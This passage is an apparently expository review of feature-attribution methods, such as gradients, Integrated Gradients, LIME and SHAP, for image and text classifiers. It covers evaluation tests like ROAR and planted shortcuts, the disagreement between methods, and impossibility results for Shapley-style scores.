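3. Train a new network on each dataset and subtract the second network's accuracy from the first's.

A positive result means that the high-ranked pixels carry more information about the label, and a random ranking scores zero on average. Ordinary fully connected networks had positive results on photographs of house numbers but did no better than random on pictures of clothing. Ordinary ResNets had negative results on CIFAR-10 and a ten-class version of ImageNet whenever k was below 40%, so the pixels with the smallest gradients were more informative. Adversarially trained networks had positive results, which increased with stronger training.

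DiffROAR shares ROAR's weaknesses, including its sensitivity to the shape of the region. If the largest gradients cluster near the object and the smallest are scattered widely, the scattered pixels may give the retrained network a better overview of the scene.

Shah and colleagues built BlockMNIST, a dataset in which it is known which part of each image matters. Each image has two squares, one above the other. One contains a handwritten 0 or 1, which determines the label, and the other contains a fixed pattern of lines unrelated to the label. The digit is on top in half of the images and at the bottom in the rest. Networks reached 99.99% accuracy, and blanking out the line pattern changed almost none of their predictions. Yet the gradients of ordinary networks highlighted both squares, while those of adversarially trained networks highlighted only the digit.

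When the digit was always on top, the ordinary networks' gradients highlighted only the digit too. Shah and colleagues call the earlier problem feature leakage, because the map for one image also marks places where the evidence appears in other images. In a simplified version, each example has ten numbers. One of the first five is +1 or −1 and gives the label, and the rest are zero. The function x₁ + x₂ + x₃ + x₄ + x₅ classifies every example correctly, and its gradient is 1 for each of the first five numbers, whichever one holds the label. Ordinary trained networks behaved the same way, and Shah and colleagues prove that a very wide network with one hidden layer can have this kind of gradient even when its margin is as large as possible.

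That gradient is correct as a slope, because raising any of the five numbers would raise the output. It is misleading only if taken to show which number produced this prediction. Gradient times input does show that here, because it gives the four empty positions a score of zero.

Adversarial training removes the leak by changing the function. If an attacker may change each number by 0.35, the sum is easy to fool, because five changes add up to 1.75 and outweigh the label's 1. A network can resist by ignoring any value between −0.35 and 0.35. Its gradient at the empty positions is then zero, and the highlighted number is the right one. Shah and colleagues trained networks against attacks of this size, and their gradients did single out the correct number. (They leave the question of how adversarial training does this in general to later work.)

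### A cleaner map of a different network

Robust and ordinary networks both classified every example of the ten-number problem correctly but computed different functions. The robust network's map is accurate for that network, but it can't explain why an ordinary network already in use made a particular decision, and it may omit the fragile patterns that the ordinary network relied on.

Replacing the ordinary network with a robust one tends to lower accuracy on ordinary inputs. In *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps*, adversarial training lowered accuracy on clothing images from 89.9% to 79.9% and on CIFAR-10 from 90.9% to 80.5%. Tsipras and colleagues prove that a tradeoff between accuracy and robustness is unavoidable in their example with weak features, where a classifier that is 99% accurate on ordinary inputs is at most 19% accurate under attack. In their experiments, adversarial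 training improved accuracy on ordinary inputs when the training set was small, but the benefit disappeared as the set grew.

How much accuracy adversarial training loses depends heavily on the strength of the attacks used. Lunk and colleagues found that training against weak attacks made saliency maps sparser at about the same accuracy as ordinary training, and Chalasani and colleagues found settings with little or no accuracy loss on images of digits and clothing. Mild adversarial training is therefore a reasonable choice for someone who hasn't yet deployed a network and wants readable gradients.

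More readable explanations aren't always more faithful. In *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps*, the average rating for whether a plain gradient map gave enough information rose from 2.1 to 3.0 out of 5 after adversarial training. The maps' scores on ROAD, a removal test, barely changed, going from 0.22 to 0.21 on clothing and from 0.20 to 0.23 on CIFAR-10. However, the score for Integrated Gradients on CIFAR-10 improved from 0.42 to 0.49.

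Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Explanation-Guided Adversarial Training for Robust and Interpretable Models*, add that adversarial training doesn't guarantee that a network relies on meaningful features. For example, a large hospital tag on an X-ray is a robust feature in Ilyas and colleagues' sense, since no faint change to the pixels erases it. A network could therefore resist attacks and have a clean, stable map while diagnosing patients from the tag. Chen and colleagues propose adding a training penalty when a network's map strays from regions that people have marked as relevant. Because the network is then trained to match those regions, a match is no longer independent evidence that the map is faithful.

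Training a network to have gradients that align with human perception can also make it more robust. Srinivas and colleagues report that Ganz, Kawar and Elad (2022) found this effect in *Do Perceptually Aligned Gradients Imply Adversarial Robustness?* Because this training can change how a network behaves under attack as well as how its maps look, an engineer who uses it to make a network easier to explain should measure the network's accuracy again afterwards. Maps of the original network no longer apply to the retrained one.

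## Do these explanations work for text classifiers?

A word can't change slightly the way a pixel can get slightly brighter. Gradient-based methods therefore take the derivative with respect to the embeddings, the vectors that represent the tokens. This derivative is well defined, but a small step away from the vector for "dull" almost never lands on the vector for another word, so the gradient measures how the classifier responds to inputs that no text can produce. Perturbation-based methods change the text itself, but deleting a word often leaves a sentence that nobody would write.

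### One score per word

The gradient for a word is a vector g as long as the word's embedding e, and a reader needs a single number. Researchers commonly reduce the vector in one of these ways:

- The norm, usually the L2 norm √(Σ gᵢ²), is the fastest rate at which the logit can change as the word's vector moves. It has no sign.
- The mean of the entries is proportional to the change in the logit when every value in the word's vector rises by the same small amount.
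- The dot product Σ gᵢeᵢ is gradient times input, added up over the vector. It estimates how much the logit would fall if the word's vector shrank to zero, and it can be negative.

Here are invented values for three words, with embeddings of only two numbers:

| Word | Embedding | Gradient | L2 norm | Mean | Dot product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "dull" | (1, 1) | (3, −3) | **4.2** | 0 | 0 |
| "plot" | (1, 0) | (1, 1) | 1.4 | **1** | 1 |
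| "slow" | (−1, −1) | (−2, −1) | 2.2 | −1.5 | **3** |

Each reduction ranks a different word first. The mean is the hardest to justify, because raising all of a word's values together doesn't correspond to any change in the language.

In *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021) used several methods to explain one prediction of a sentiment classifier built on BERT, a pretrained transformer. The gradient's L2 norm gave the name "eastwood" the highest score in the sentence, the dot product and LIME gave it the lowest, and Integrated Gradients gave it a middling one. A developer who suspected that the classifier had linked certain names to a label could find that suspicion supported or refuted, depending on the method.

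*A Diagnostic Study of Explainability Techniques for Text Classification* (Atanasova, Simonsen and colleagues, 2020) compared nine methods and variants on film reviews, tweets and pairs of sentences to find out which reduction works best. The study used three kinds of network and trained five copies of each. Each method's grade is its average score on five properties: a removal test, agreement with the words that people had marked as important, how well the explanation's scores predict the classifier's confidence, and two checks that similar activity inside the network goes with similar explanations.

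Gradient-based methods with the L2 norm came first in seven of the nine combinations of task and network, and LIME in the other two. How each word's vector was reduced to a single score mattered more than the choice of method. For BERT, gradient times input scored 0.80, 0.68 and 0.75 on the three tasks with the L2 norm, but 0.36, 0.43 and 0.31 with the mean. The mean is the dot product of gradient and input divided by the number of dimensions, so it ranks the words of a text in the same order as the dot product. On film reviews, assigning random scores to words got 0.52, better than gradient times input with the mean, occlusion and sampled Shapley values.

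The average mixes faithfulness with plausibility, since one of the five properties is agreement with people. Atanasova and colleagues found that methods that score well on one don't reliably score well on the other. Gradient-based methods also did best on the removal test alone, but that test masks words, and the networks may never have been trained on masked text.

### Which methods find a planted shortcut?

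Bastings and colleagues avoided masking by planting a feature, as others had done with images:

1. They invented tokens that occur nowhere in the data and chose a rule that links them to the label. In the simplest rule, one token gives the label. In the second, that token counts only if another special token is also present. In the third, the order of two tokens decides.
2. They inserted the tokens into copies of real texts, set the labels by the rule, and added the copies to the training data, which grew by 20%.
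3. They checked that the classifier used the rule. On test texts that all contained the shortcut, every classifier was at least 99.7% accurate, while classifiers trained on the original data scored 50%, the same as guessing.
4. They measured precision, the share of the shortcut's one or two tokens that appeared in the top one or two places of the explanation.

These are the precisions for short film reviews, for BERT and for an LSTM (an older recurrent network that processes a text word by word):

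| Method | LSTM, one token | LSTM, token in context | LSTM, ordered pair | BERT, one token | BERT, token in context | BERT, ordered pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient, L2 norm | 0.95 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Gradient, mean | 0.28 | 0.23 | 0.28 | 0.41 | 0.44 | 0.42 |
| Gradient times input (dot product) | 1.00 | 0.76 | 0.92 | 0.29 | 0.58 | 0.31 |
| Integrated Gradients, zero baseline | 1.00 | 0.72 | 0.83 | 0.29 | 0.58 | 0.31 |
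| Integrated Gradients, placeholder-token baseline | 1.00 | 0.87 | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.58 | 0.71 |
| LIME, 3,000 altered copies | 1.00 | 0.84 | 0.85 | 0.98 | 0.88 | 0.77 |

The gradient's norm was nearly perfect on BERT, including on the other two datasets, where its worst result was 0.87. On the LSTM it typically found only one token of a pair. Gradient times input did better on the LSTM than on BERT. Bastings and colleagues suspect that BERT's skip connections make its gradients less noisy, but they did not test this. LIME was never the worst choice, but it needed at least 1,000 perturbed copies of the input to do well on longer texts.

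The choice of baseline for Integrated Gradients greatly affected the results. Precision on the ordered pair fell to 0.14 when the baseline was BERT's padding token, which fills up short texts. Taking more steps along the path hardly helped. Settings like these can explain failures in other studies. Another team had found single-token shortcuts only 12% to 13% of the time, which Bastings and colleagues attribute to that team's use of the mean.

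They recommend the L2 norm for BERT users who want to know whether a simple combination of tokens decides the label. The evidence supports that narrow advice, though each figure comes from a single training run. The evidence doesn't show which method is best for ordinary text. Madsen, Meade and colleagues (2021) object in *Evaluating the Faithfulness of Importance Measures in NLP* that a classifier can behave very differently on texts with a planted shortcut and texts without one. The norm also can't show which words counted against a label, which matters when explaining a mixed review.

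### Do retrained classifiers get the same explanation?

Zafar, Donini and colleagues (2021), in *On the Lack of Robust Interpretability of Neural Text Classifiers*, fine-tuned four pretrained transformers twice on each of four datasets. Both runs started from the same pretrained weights, but the small network on top, which turns the transformer's output into a class, started from different random weights. The two copies predicted the same class for the vast majority of test texts.

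For those texts, they took the top quarter of the words in each copy's explanation and computed the Jaccard index between the two sets. They then replaced the first copy's trained top part with random weights and compared the result with the original. These are the averages over the 16 combinations of transformer and dataset:

| Comparison | Gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated Gradients | KernelSHAP |
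|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two trained copies | 0.68 | 0.67 | 0.56 | 0.65 |
| Trained copy and copy with a random top part | 0.69 | 0.64 | 0.50 | 0.29 |

Two random selections of a quarter of the words would have an index of about 0.14. An index of 0.68 means that the two copies share roughly four-fifths of their highlighted words. Zafar and colleagues count this as a failure, because they expect equivalent networks to have identical explanations. But the axiom they appeal to, implementation invariance, applies only to networks that agree on every input. These copies agree only on most real texts, so each explanation may be right for its own copy.

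The second row is harder to interpret. When words were ranked by the gradient's norm, a trained classifier shared as many top words with a version of itself whose top part was random as with a second trained classifier. That version still had the fine-tuned transformer, so it kept some of what it had learned from the task, and the norm seems to depend mostly on the transformer. Only KernelSHAP's explanations clearly changed when the top part was random.

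Kokhlikyan and colleagues got a different result when they randomised BERT's layers one by one from the top. The cosine similarity between the old and new Integrated Gradients scores was close to zero after they randomised only the top layer. However, they added up each word's values with their signs, while Zafar and colleagues used the L2 norm, which discards signs. A random top layer can turn evidence for a class into evidence against it without changing which words have the largest effect. Keeping or discarding signs also determined whether Integrated Gradients passed the randomisation test on images. Kokhlikyan and colleagues averaged over only ten texts.

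Zafar and colleagues also masked words in order of importance until the classifier's answer changed. Even on networks with a random top part, every method's ranking changed the answer sooner than a random order did, and KernelSHAP's needed only about half as many masked words as the random order. A faithful explanation should do this even for such a network, so a good score on this test is no evidence that the classifier's answers are sensible.

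### Keeping the words on which retrained networks agree

Melamed and Caruana build a word-selection method on their result that retrained networks have unrelated off-subspace gradients. It treats a word with a very large or unrepeatable gradient as noise:

1. Train several extra copies of the classifier from different random starts.
2. For every word, compute the gradient with respect to its vector in the classifier and in each copy.
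3. Discard the words whose gradient norm in the classifier is above a threshold.
4. Rank the rest by the average absolute cosine similarity between the classifier's gradient and the copies' gradients, and highlight the top ten.

They tried it on a classifier of film reviews. Each review has 500 words with 64 values per word, so d = 32,000. About 4,000 directions account for 95% of the variance in the data and 6,000 for practically all of it, which leaves about 26,000 directions in which the reviews hardly vary. Some of these come from the blank padding at the end of short reviews. They set the threshold at 0.1 after rescaling the norms, because a histogram of one review's word gradients had a gap there.

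In a scathing review of an action film, the words with the largest gradients were mostly neutral, as were the words LIME and SHAP picked. The new method highlighted phrases such as "poor story" and "impossible plot". In a malicious script, it highlighted commands for downloading and running hidden code, while the largest gradients were on routine network settings.

This evidence is thin. Melamed and Caruana show one review and one script, and they judge the highlighted words by whether they make sense to a person, which tests plausibility. They report no removal test and no planted feature. Their theorem covers a two-layer network, but the review classifier is an LSTM. Comparing gradients also makes sense only if all the copies share the same word vectors, since otherwise the same vector position means different things in different copies.

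The third step is also risky. On BERT, the tokens with the largest gradient norms were almost always the planted shortcut, so discarding large gradients could remove the words that decided the answer. The fourth step drops any word that only the classifier in use depends on. If a classifier relied on "eastwood" because of an accident of training, its explanation would look sensible but omit that word. Running the method on Bastings and colleagues' shortcuts would show how serious this is.

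### Reducing a question to one word

An early paper, *Pathologies of Neural Models Make Interpretations Difficult* (Feng, Wallace and colleagues, 2018), showed the largest problem with removing words from a text. Feng and colleagues repeatedly deleted the least important word, measured by gradient times input, as long as the network's answer stayed the same, and searched over several orders of deletion for the shortest text that kept the answer. They did this for questions about a paragraph, questions about a photograph, and pairs of sentences where the network decides whether the first implies or contradicts the second.

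The network correctly answered "What did Tesla spend Astor's money on?" with a confidence of 0.78. It gave the same answer to the single word "did", with a confidence of 0.91. On average, 2.3 words of a question about a paragraph or a photograph were enough to get the same answer, as were 1.5 words of one sentence in a pair. Sentiment classifiers behaved similarly.

People did much worse when they saw only the remaining words. Their score on the questions about paragraphs fell from 81 to 32, and their accuracy on the questions about photographs fell from 76% to 41%. When asked to choose between the remaining words and words left by random deletion, they chose almost at random. A network with a different architecture also gave the same answer for 81% of the reduced sentence pairs, which suggests that the networks had learned similar patterns from the data.

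Feng and colleagues attribute the problem to the network rather than the explanation method. In a question about where the Broncos practised for the Super Bowl, the gradient ranked "Broncos" as the least important word. Readers need that word to know which team the question is about, but the network's confidence stayed at about 0.9 without it, so the low score correctly described the network. The rankings were also unstable. In another question, "advertisement" went from the most important word to the least important after one supposedly unimportant word was deleted, so a ranking for the full text may not predict what happens after two deletions.

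An explanation that highlighted only "did" would pass a sufficiency test perfectly. To address this, Feng and colleagues trained the network further, rewarding it for being unsure about the reduced texts. Accuracy on normal questions stayed about the same, and the shortest sufficient question about a paragraph grew from 2.3 words to 5.0 on average. The Tesla question now shrank to "spend Astor money on ?", which at least mentions the topic. Further training on randomly shortened texts did not have this effect.

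### Training classifiers on masked text

Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021), in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, explain why such behaviour undermines explanations. When hiding a word lowers a particular network's confidence, hiding the word clearly caused the drop. But people expect an explanation to reflect what the classifier learned from its data, and the classifier's output on masked text may depend on other things. Suppose someone fine-tunes BERT to judge the sentiment of single words and then explains a prediction by replacing the word with BERT's mask token. Every explanation compares the classifier's output on the word with its output on a bare mask, which the training data never covered. Pretraining and the random seed determine the output on the mask.

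Their solution is to add a masked copy of every text during training, with its original label and only 5%, 10%, 20% or 50% of its words visible. On average over six datasets, accuracy on ordinary text fell by 0.7 points, while accuracy on text with random words hidden rose by up to 22.9 points. For classifiers without this training, the best ways to hide a word were the mask token and attention masking. Replacing hidden words with a language model's guesses was regularly more than 10 points worse than the best method. After masked training, the choice of method made little difference.

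Explanations of the retrained classifiers usually scored worse on sufficiency and comprehensiveness. On one dataset, the best of several hundred random selections of words had a sufficiency of −1.5 for the ordinary classifier and 15.4 for the retrained one. A negative value means that the classifier was more confident with a few words than with the whole text. Hase and colleagues explain that it is easy to find a few words that push an ordinary classifier's confidence to an extreme, as Feng and colleagues showed with "did". A better score on an ordinary classifier can therefore reflect the classifier's odd reactions to fragments of text.

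They also found that with a limit of 1,000 runs of the network, random search beat LIME on sufficiency in nine of ten comparisons. The only method that consistently beat random search started from ten random selections and swapped words whenever that improved the score. It optimises the score the test reports, so its win doesn't show that its explanations are faithful in any wider sense.

Masked training rewards a classifier for making its best guess from whatever words remain, whereas Feng and colleagues' remedy rewards it for being uncertain. A classifier trained with masking learns, in effect, how likely the label is given the visible words, so its scores on masked text are close to those that conditional Shapley values use. As with adversarial training, an explanation of the new classifier doesn't apply to the one it replaced.

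### Removing redundant words one round at a time

Redundancy misleads remove-and-retrain (ROAR) tests on text as it does on images. If "great" is masked in "The movie is great. I really liked it", the retrained classifier can still use "liked". Madsen and colleagues' solution, Recursive ROAR, masks the 10% of words ranked most important, retrains the classifier, computes new explanations with it, masks another 10%, and so on, so a later round can mask "liked". On the artificial dataset from the original ROAR paper, the recursive version matched the correct order of removal and the original did not.

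They scored each method by the area between its accuracy curve and the curve for random masking, as a percentage of the area that would result if the first step destroyed all the information. Zero means no better than random. For RoBERTa, these are some of the averages over five runs:

| Method | Film reviews | Sentence pairs | Simple stories with questions, hardest set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient, L2 norm | 25 | 51 | 34 |
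| Gradient times input | 17 | 41 | 22 |
| Integrated Gradients | 35 | 57 | −28 |

Integrated Gradients takes about 50 times as much computation as the gradient, yet it was the worst of the three methods on all three sets of stories. With an LSTM on sentence pairs, Integrated Gradients scored −14, while the network's attention weights scored 37. Madsen and colleagues conclude that no single method can be recommended for all text classifiers and that users should measure faithfulness for their own task and model.

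Recursive ROAR evaluates an architecture, though, not a deployed classifier. It can also leak the label. If the explanation of a negative review marks "bad", masking removes "bad" from negative reviews but leaves it in positive ones, where it now signals a positive label. This leak makes an explanation method look less faithful than it is.

Madsen, Reddy and Chandar (2023), in *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models*, removed the need for retraining. During fine-tuning, half of each batch of texts stays intact, and the other half has a random share of its words masked, from none to all. This lets the classifier handle any pattern of masks, so the recursive test can run on it directly. To check that the test's masked texts were not unusual inputs for the classifier, the researchers compared its internal activity on them with its activity on masked validation texts. This check can detect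 unusual inputs but can't rule them out.

They tested nine kinds of explanation on 16 datasets. Methods that mask words were generally more faithful than gradient-based ones. Atanasova and colleagues found the opposite, with occlusion and Shapley sampling doing poorly. Masked training is a likely reason for the difference, because occlusion is least reliable when a classifier has never learned to handle a mask. One of the masking methods also has a built-in advantage, because it searches for the ranking of words that scores best on the test itself. Masked training has the drawback that it must be planned before fine-tuning. A classifier already in use would have to be replaced, and its past decisions would remain unexplained.

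### Large language models as classifiers

A large language model can classify a review without any fine-tuning. It receives the review with an instruction and generates a word such as "Negative". An attribution then scores every token of the prompt, including the instruction, by its effect on that word's logit. Anyone who only prompts the model has no training step in which to add masked text, and Madsen and colleagues warned in 2021 that repeated fine-tuning would be difficult for large models.

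Huang and Chan (2026), in *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, found a flaw in a test designed for this setting. The test keeps each token with a probability equal to its score, which is between 0 and 1, and replaces the vectors of the other tokens with zeros. It then measures how far the next-word probabilities shift, relative to the shift when every vector is zero. The explanation gets a good sufficiency score if the shift is small.

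However, a method can do well by giving every word a high score. Suppose method A scores four words 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6, and method B gives the squares of those scores, 0.81, 0.64, 0.49 and 0.36. The rankings are identical, but A keeps 3.0 words on average and B keeps 2.3, so A will tend to look more faithful. Huang and Chan raise each method's scores to whatever power brings their average to a chosen value π. For π = 0.5, the powers are about 2.56 for A and 1.28 for B, and both sets of scores become 0.76, 0.56, 0.40 and 0.27, so the two methods get the same result. Repeating this for all values of π gives a curve that also shows whether the evidence is in a few words or many.

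They applied the corrected test to Llama and Mistral models, on classification and open-ended writing. Their new method, which combines gradients with the model's attention, did well when the test removed the important tokens, but no method was consistently best when the test kept them. Since the test and the new method come from the same paper, a comparison on planted shortcuts would be a useful independent check.

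The correction equalises how much text remains, but not how unusual that text is to the model. A model that has never seen a zero vector in place of a word may react to the zeros themselves. Hase and colleagues found that zero vectors did up to 10 points worse than the mask token for BERT on short film reviews. Models such as Llama have no mask token to use instead.

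## Why do methods disagree, and can one be right for every network?

A developer who explains one prediction with several methods will often get conflicting answers. For example, the gradient's norm ranked the name "eastwood" highest in its sentence, and LIME ranked it lowest. In *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists at US technology and finance companies. Of the 25, 22 almost always used more than one method on the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the methods disagree. They counted it as disagreement when methods picked different top features, ordered them differently or gave a feature opposite signs. One interviewee had seen a past bankruptcy count towards a loan denial in one explanation and against it in another. They didn't count differences in the scores themselves, since 24 of them thought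 scores from different methods were not comparable.

### How much methods disagree

Krishna and colleagues compared six methods (the plain gradient, gradient times input, Integrated Gradients, SmoothGrad, LIME and KernelSHAP) on tables, news articles and photographs. Their simplest measure is the share of the top k features that two explanations have in common. A stricter one, rank agreement, counts a shared feature only if it has the same rank in both.

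- For a neural network that scores criminal defendants' risk from seven features, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods ranked the features in roughly opposite orders for at least some defendants. The share of common features looked better, but two lists of five features out of seven must share at least three.
- For an LSTM that sorts news articles by topic, rank agreement on the top 11 words was below 0.1 for most pairs.
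- For a ResNet-18 on photographs, LIME and KernelSHAP shared 95% of their top regions. But the rank correlation between Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad, computed over single pixels, was 0.001.

Methods tended to disagree more when there were more features or the model was more complex. They agreed closely on photographs partly because they ranked regions that were ready-made outlines of objects, and each photograph probably had few of these.

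In a separate study, 25 researchers and engineers looked at pairs of conflicting explanations for the defendant model and said which they would rely on. They chose KernelSHAP in 67% of the disagreements that involved it, and gradient times input in 7%. Their most common reasons were that one method had a better theory or a newer paper (33%), that one explanation matched their intuition (32%), and that LIME and SHAP suit tabular data (23%). The second reason is a judgement of plausibility. Of the 14 participants who had met such conflicts in their own work, seven relied on personal rules of thumb, five had no way to decide, and only two used a measure of faithfulness.

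The choice of method can also change conclusions about the networks. Elangovan and Ting (2026), in *Explanation Stability Is a Property of the Model–Method Pair, Not the Model*, trained three networks to classify chest X-rays and compared each network's saliency maps before and after fine-tuning. Here "stability" means that the map stays the same while the network changes. They used two relatives of Grad-CAM and measured the overlap between the highlighted regions on 2,430 images that every network classified correctly both times:

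| Network | Overlap with LayerCAM | Overlap with Grad-CAM++ |
|---|---|---|
| InceptionV3 | 0.777 | 0.643 |
| DenseNet201 | 0.699 | 0.690 |
| ResNet50V2 | 0.519 | 0.383 |

InceptionV3 is the most stable network under LayerCAM, but DenseNet201 is the most stable under Grad-CAM++. Only these top two networks swap places, though Elangovan and Ting call this a complete reversal. The overlap between maps is also an uncertain guide to quality. Fine-tuning improved all three networks, so a faithful map could change for good reason, and maps that cover most of the image overlap whatever the network has learned.

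### Each method fits a line to different inputs

Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2022), in *Which Explanation Should I Choose?*, explain much of the disagreement by showing that eight popular methods do the same thing in different places. Each finds the linear function g that best matches the classifier f over some set of altered inputs, which they call a neighbourhood:

g* = the linear g that minimises the average of loss(f, g) over altered copies of x

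The methods differ in how they alter x and in whether g has to match the classifier's outputs or its slopes:

| Method | Altered copies of x | g matches |
|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | x plus vanishingly small noise | slopes |
| SmoothGrad | x plus noise | slopes |
| C-LIME (LIME with continuous noise) | x plus noise | outputs |
| Gradient times input | x multiplied by a number just below 1 | slopes |
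| Integrated Gradients, zero baseline | x multiplied by a random number from 0 to 1 | slopes |
| Occlusion | x with one feature set to zero | outputs |
| LIME, KernelSHAP | x with random features set to zero, under different weights | outputs |

Guided Backpropagation and Grad-CAM don't fit this scheme. For a linear classifier, the first three methods return the weights, and the others return each weight times the feature's value. This accounts for a pattern that Krishna and colleagues found on tabular data, where the plain gradient agreed with SmoothGrad and gradient times input agreed with Integrated Gradients, but methods from different pairs mostly disagreed.

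Han and colleagues also prove a "no free lunch" theorem. However well an explanation matches the classifier in one neighbourhood, there is another where its worst error is at least as large as the worst error of the best single linear function over all inputs. For example, the saturated function from earlier has slope 1 up to x = 1 and slope 0 afterwards, so any single slope must be wrong by at least ½ somewhere. At x = 2 the plain gradient is 0, which is right nearby but wrong by 1 below x = 1. Integrated Gradients uses the average slope of ½, which is wrong by ½ everywhere but gives the correct total change from 0 to 2.

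The theorem doesn't apply when f is linear, since one linear function then fits everywhere. It is also weaker than its name suggests, because the neighbourhood where a method does badly may be far from anything the user cares about. Still, it shows that no method can be called best until someone has chosen a neighbourhood. In a test on a network that predicts life expectancy, LIME, KernelSHAP, occlusion, Integrated Gradients and gradient times input did best when the test replaced features with zeros, while the plain gradient and SmoothGrad did best when it added noise.

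Han and colleagues suggest choosing methods that recover the model's weights when the model is linear. For continuous data, this favours the plain gradient, SmoothGrad and C-LIME. But this rule only makes sense if the user wants slopes, and a lender comparing two applicants doesn't.

Another response is to change the model. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) adds agreement between explanation methods to the training objective, so that a developer can control how much they agree. But agreement between methods doesn't make their explanations informative, as the next theorem shows.

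### Equal scores, opposite behaviour

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, study methods that are complete and linear, such as Integrated Gradients and SHAP. A method is complete if its scores add up to the model's output f(x) minus its average output over the baseline, which may be one reference input or a whole dataset. It is linear if, whenever the model is a sum of single-feature functions, each feature gets the score it would get if its function were the whole model.

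Suppose that a model has one feature, the baseline is 0 and the input is x = 1. Any complete method must then give the feature a score of f(1) − f(0), which leaves the slope at 1 undetermined:

| Model | Score for x | Effect of a small increase in x |
|---|---|---|
| f(x) = x | 1 | output rises |
| 3x up to x = ½, then 2 − x | 1 | output falls |
| 2x up to x = ½, then 1 | 1 | none |
| x up to x = ½, then 1 − x | 0 | output falls |

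The first two models have equal attributions but opposite local behaviour. The last model has a score of zero although its output depends on x. Adding 5x₂ to each model doesn't change the scores for x, because the methods are linear, so extra features don't help. Integrated Gradients and SHAP agree exactly on all four models, so checking one against the other wouldn't help a user.

The general theorem concerns a user who receives the attribution for an input and has to decide between two descriptions of how the output responds when feature j moves by up to δ. It needs two conditions. The baseline must include values of the feature outside that range. The possible models must also include those that follow either description inside the range and consist of two linear pieces outside it, a condition that moderately large ReLU networks meet. Then, for any rule that decides from the attribution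 alone,

specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

Here sensitivity is the rule's worst-case success rate on models that fit one description, and specificity is its worst-case success rate on models that fit the other. If a rule recognises every rising model at least 90% of the time, it recognises some falling models at most 10% of the time. A user could do as well by ignoring the attribution and randomly answering "rising" 90% of the time. As in the table, the proof fixes the model's behaviour near x and changes the model farther from x until the score takes any desired value.

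The theorem implies that two common uses of these scores need further assumptions. Without them, a rejected applicant can't learn from the scores whether raising or lowering a feature would help, and an engineer can't learn whether the output responds to a watermark. Bilodeau and colleagues mention a study of cancer trials that took Shapley values near zero to mean that an eligibility rule had no effect on survival. The theorem shows that the scores alone couldn't support this conclusion, though it may still be correct.

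### Does this happen in trained networks?

The theorem covers the worst case, so it doesn't show whether ordinary training produces such models. It also doesn't apply to LIME and SmoothGrad, which are not complete, or to the plain gradient, which correctly gives the direction of a small enough change for every model in the table.

Bilodeau and colleagues tested both uses on five tabular and three image datasets, with ten networks for each. SHAP and Integrated Gradients performed close to random guessing in almost every case. The plain gradient, SmoothGrad and LIME did much better on some of the tabular datasets, but on images every method was close to random guessing.

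Part of the failure on tabular data arises because the test used a score's sign and size to decide whether raising a feature would raise the output. For the linear model f(x) = 3x with baseline 0, Integrated Gradients gives x = −1 a score of −3, although raising x raises the output. The tabular datasets were centred on zero, so roughly half of their values would get scores with the wrong sign for this purpose even if the network were linear. This may be why Integrated Gradients generally did better with each feature's minimum as the baseline, since no value lies below it. The test still reflects actual practice, because people do interpret scores this way. The image results are harder to extend to whole superpixels or watermarks, which may behave differently from the single pixels the test changed.

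### Asking the model directly

The theorem limits what a user can learn from the attribution alone, but the user can also change the feature and run the model again. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that this works when the model's slope has a known limit L. If the output changes by ε somewhere in the range, it must differ from its usual value over a stretch of length at least ε/L, because it can't change instantly. Enough random trials will land in that stretch. For a watermark of ten pixels and L = 1, about 20,000 runs detect a 1% change in the output with over 90% probability, and the test never reports a change when there is none.

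This direct test requires the user to name the features first. The number of runs it needs grows exponentially with the number of features that vary together, and steeper networks need more runs. Knowing L doesn't exempt Integrated Gradients or SHAP from the impossibility theorem, because the proof also works for models with limited slopes.

### Can exact Shapley values mislead?

Marques-Silva and Huang (2023), in *Explainability is NOT a Game*, object even to exact Shapley values. They start from a logical definition of relevance. A set of features is sufficient if fixing those features at their current values guarantees the prediction, whatever values the other features take. A feature is relevant if it belongs to at least one sufficient set that stops being sufficient if any feature is removed.

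One of their examples is a classifier with four inputs that are each 0 or 1. It outputs 1 only if x₁ = 0 and exactly one of the other three inputs is 1. At (0, 0, 0, 0) the output is 0. Fixing x₂, x₃ and x₄ at 0 guarantees this output and no smaller set does, so x₁ is irrelevant. Yet if hidden inputs are equally likely to be 0 or 1, x₁ has the largest Shapley value in magnitude, 0.17, compared with −0.12 for each of the other three.

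The score is positive because fixing x₁ at 0 doubles the average output from 3/16 to 3/8, so it correctly describes an effect on the average. The value of x₁ also matters in a way the logical definition doesn't capture. While x₁ is 0, changing any one of the other inputs flips the answer, but if x₁ were 1, no change to the other inputs could flip it. Still, a rejected applicant who took the largest score as the main reason for the rejection would be misled, because changing x₁ alone leaves the answer at 0.

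Marques-Silva and Huang checked all 65,534 non-constant classifiers with four binary features. In 62% of them, an irrelevant feature outranked a relevant one by Shapley value for at least one of the 16 possible inputs, and in 1.9% an irrelevant feature had the largest score for at least one input. Counted over individual predictions, the rates are about 10% and 0.16%. Huang and Marques-Silva (2023), in *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability*, later proved that classifiers with these problems exist for any larger number of features, but the proof doesn't show how often trained networks behave this way.

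The critics now want to correct Shapley values rather than abandon them. In *The Explanation Game*, Marques-Silva, Huang and Létoffé (2025) keep the averaging rule but replace the definition of v(S), the score of a set of features. Marques-Silva presented a corrected version called nuSHAP in a July 2026 invited talk, *Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution*. Other researchers have proposed alternatives, and *Towards Trustable SHAP Scores* (2025) mentions one that uses power indices, which measure a voter's influence in voting theory.

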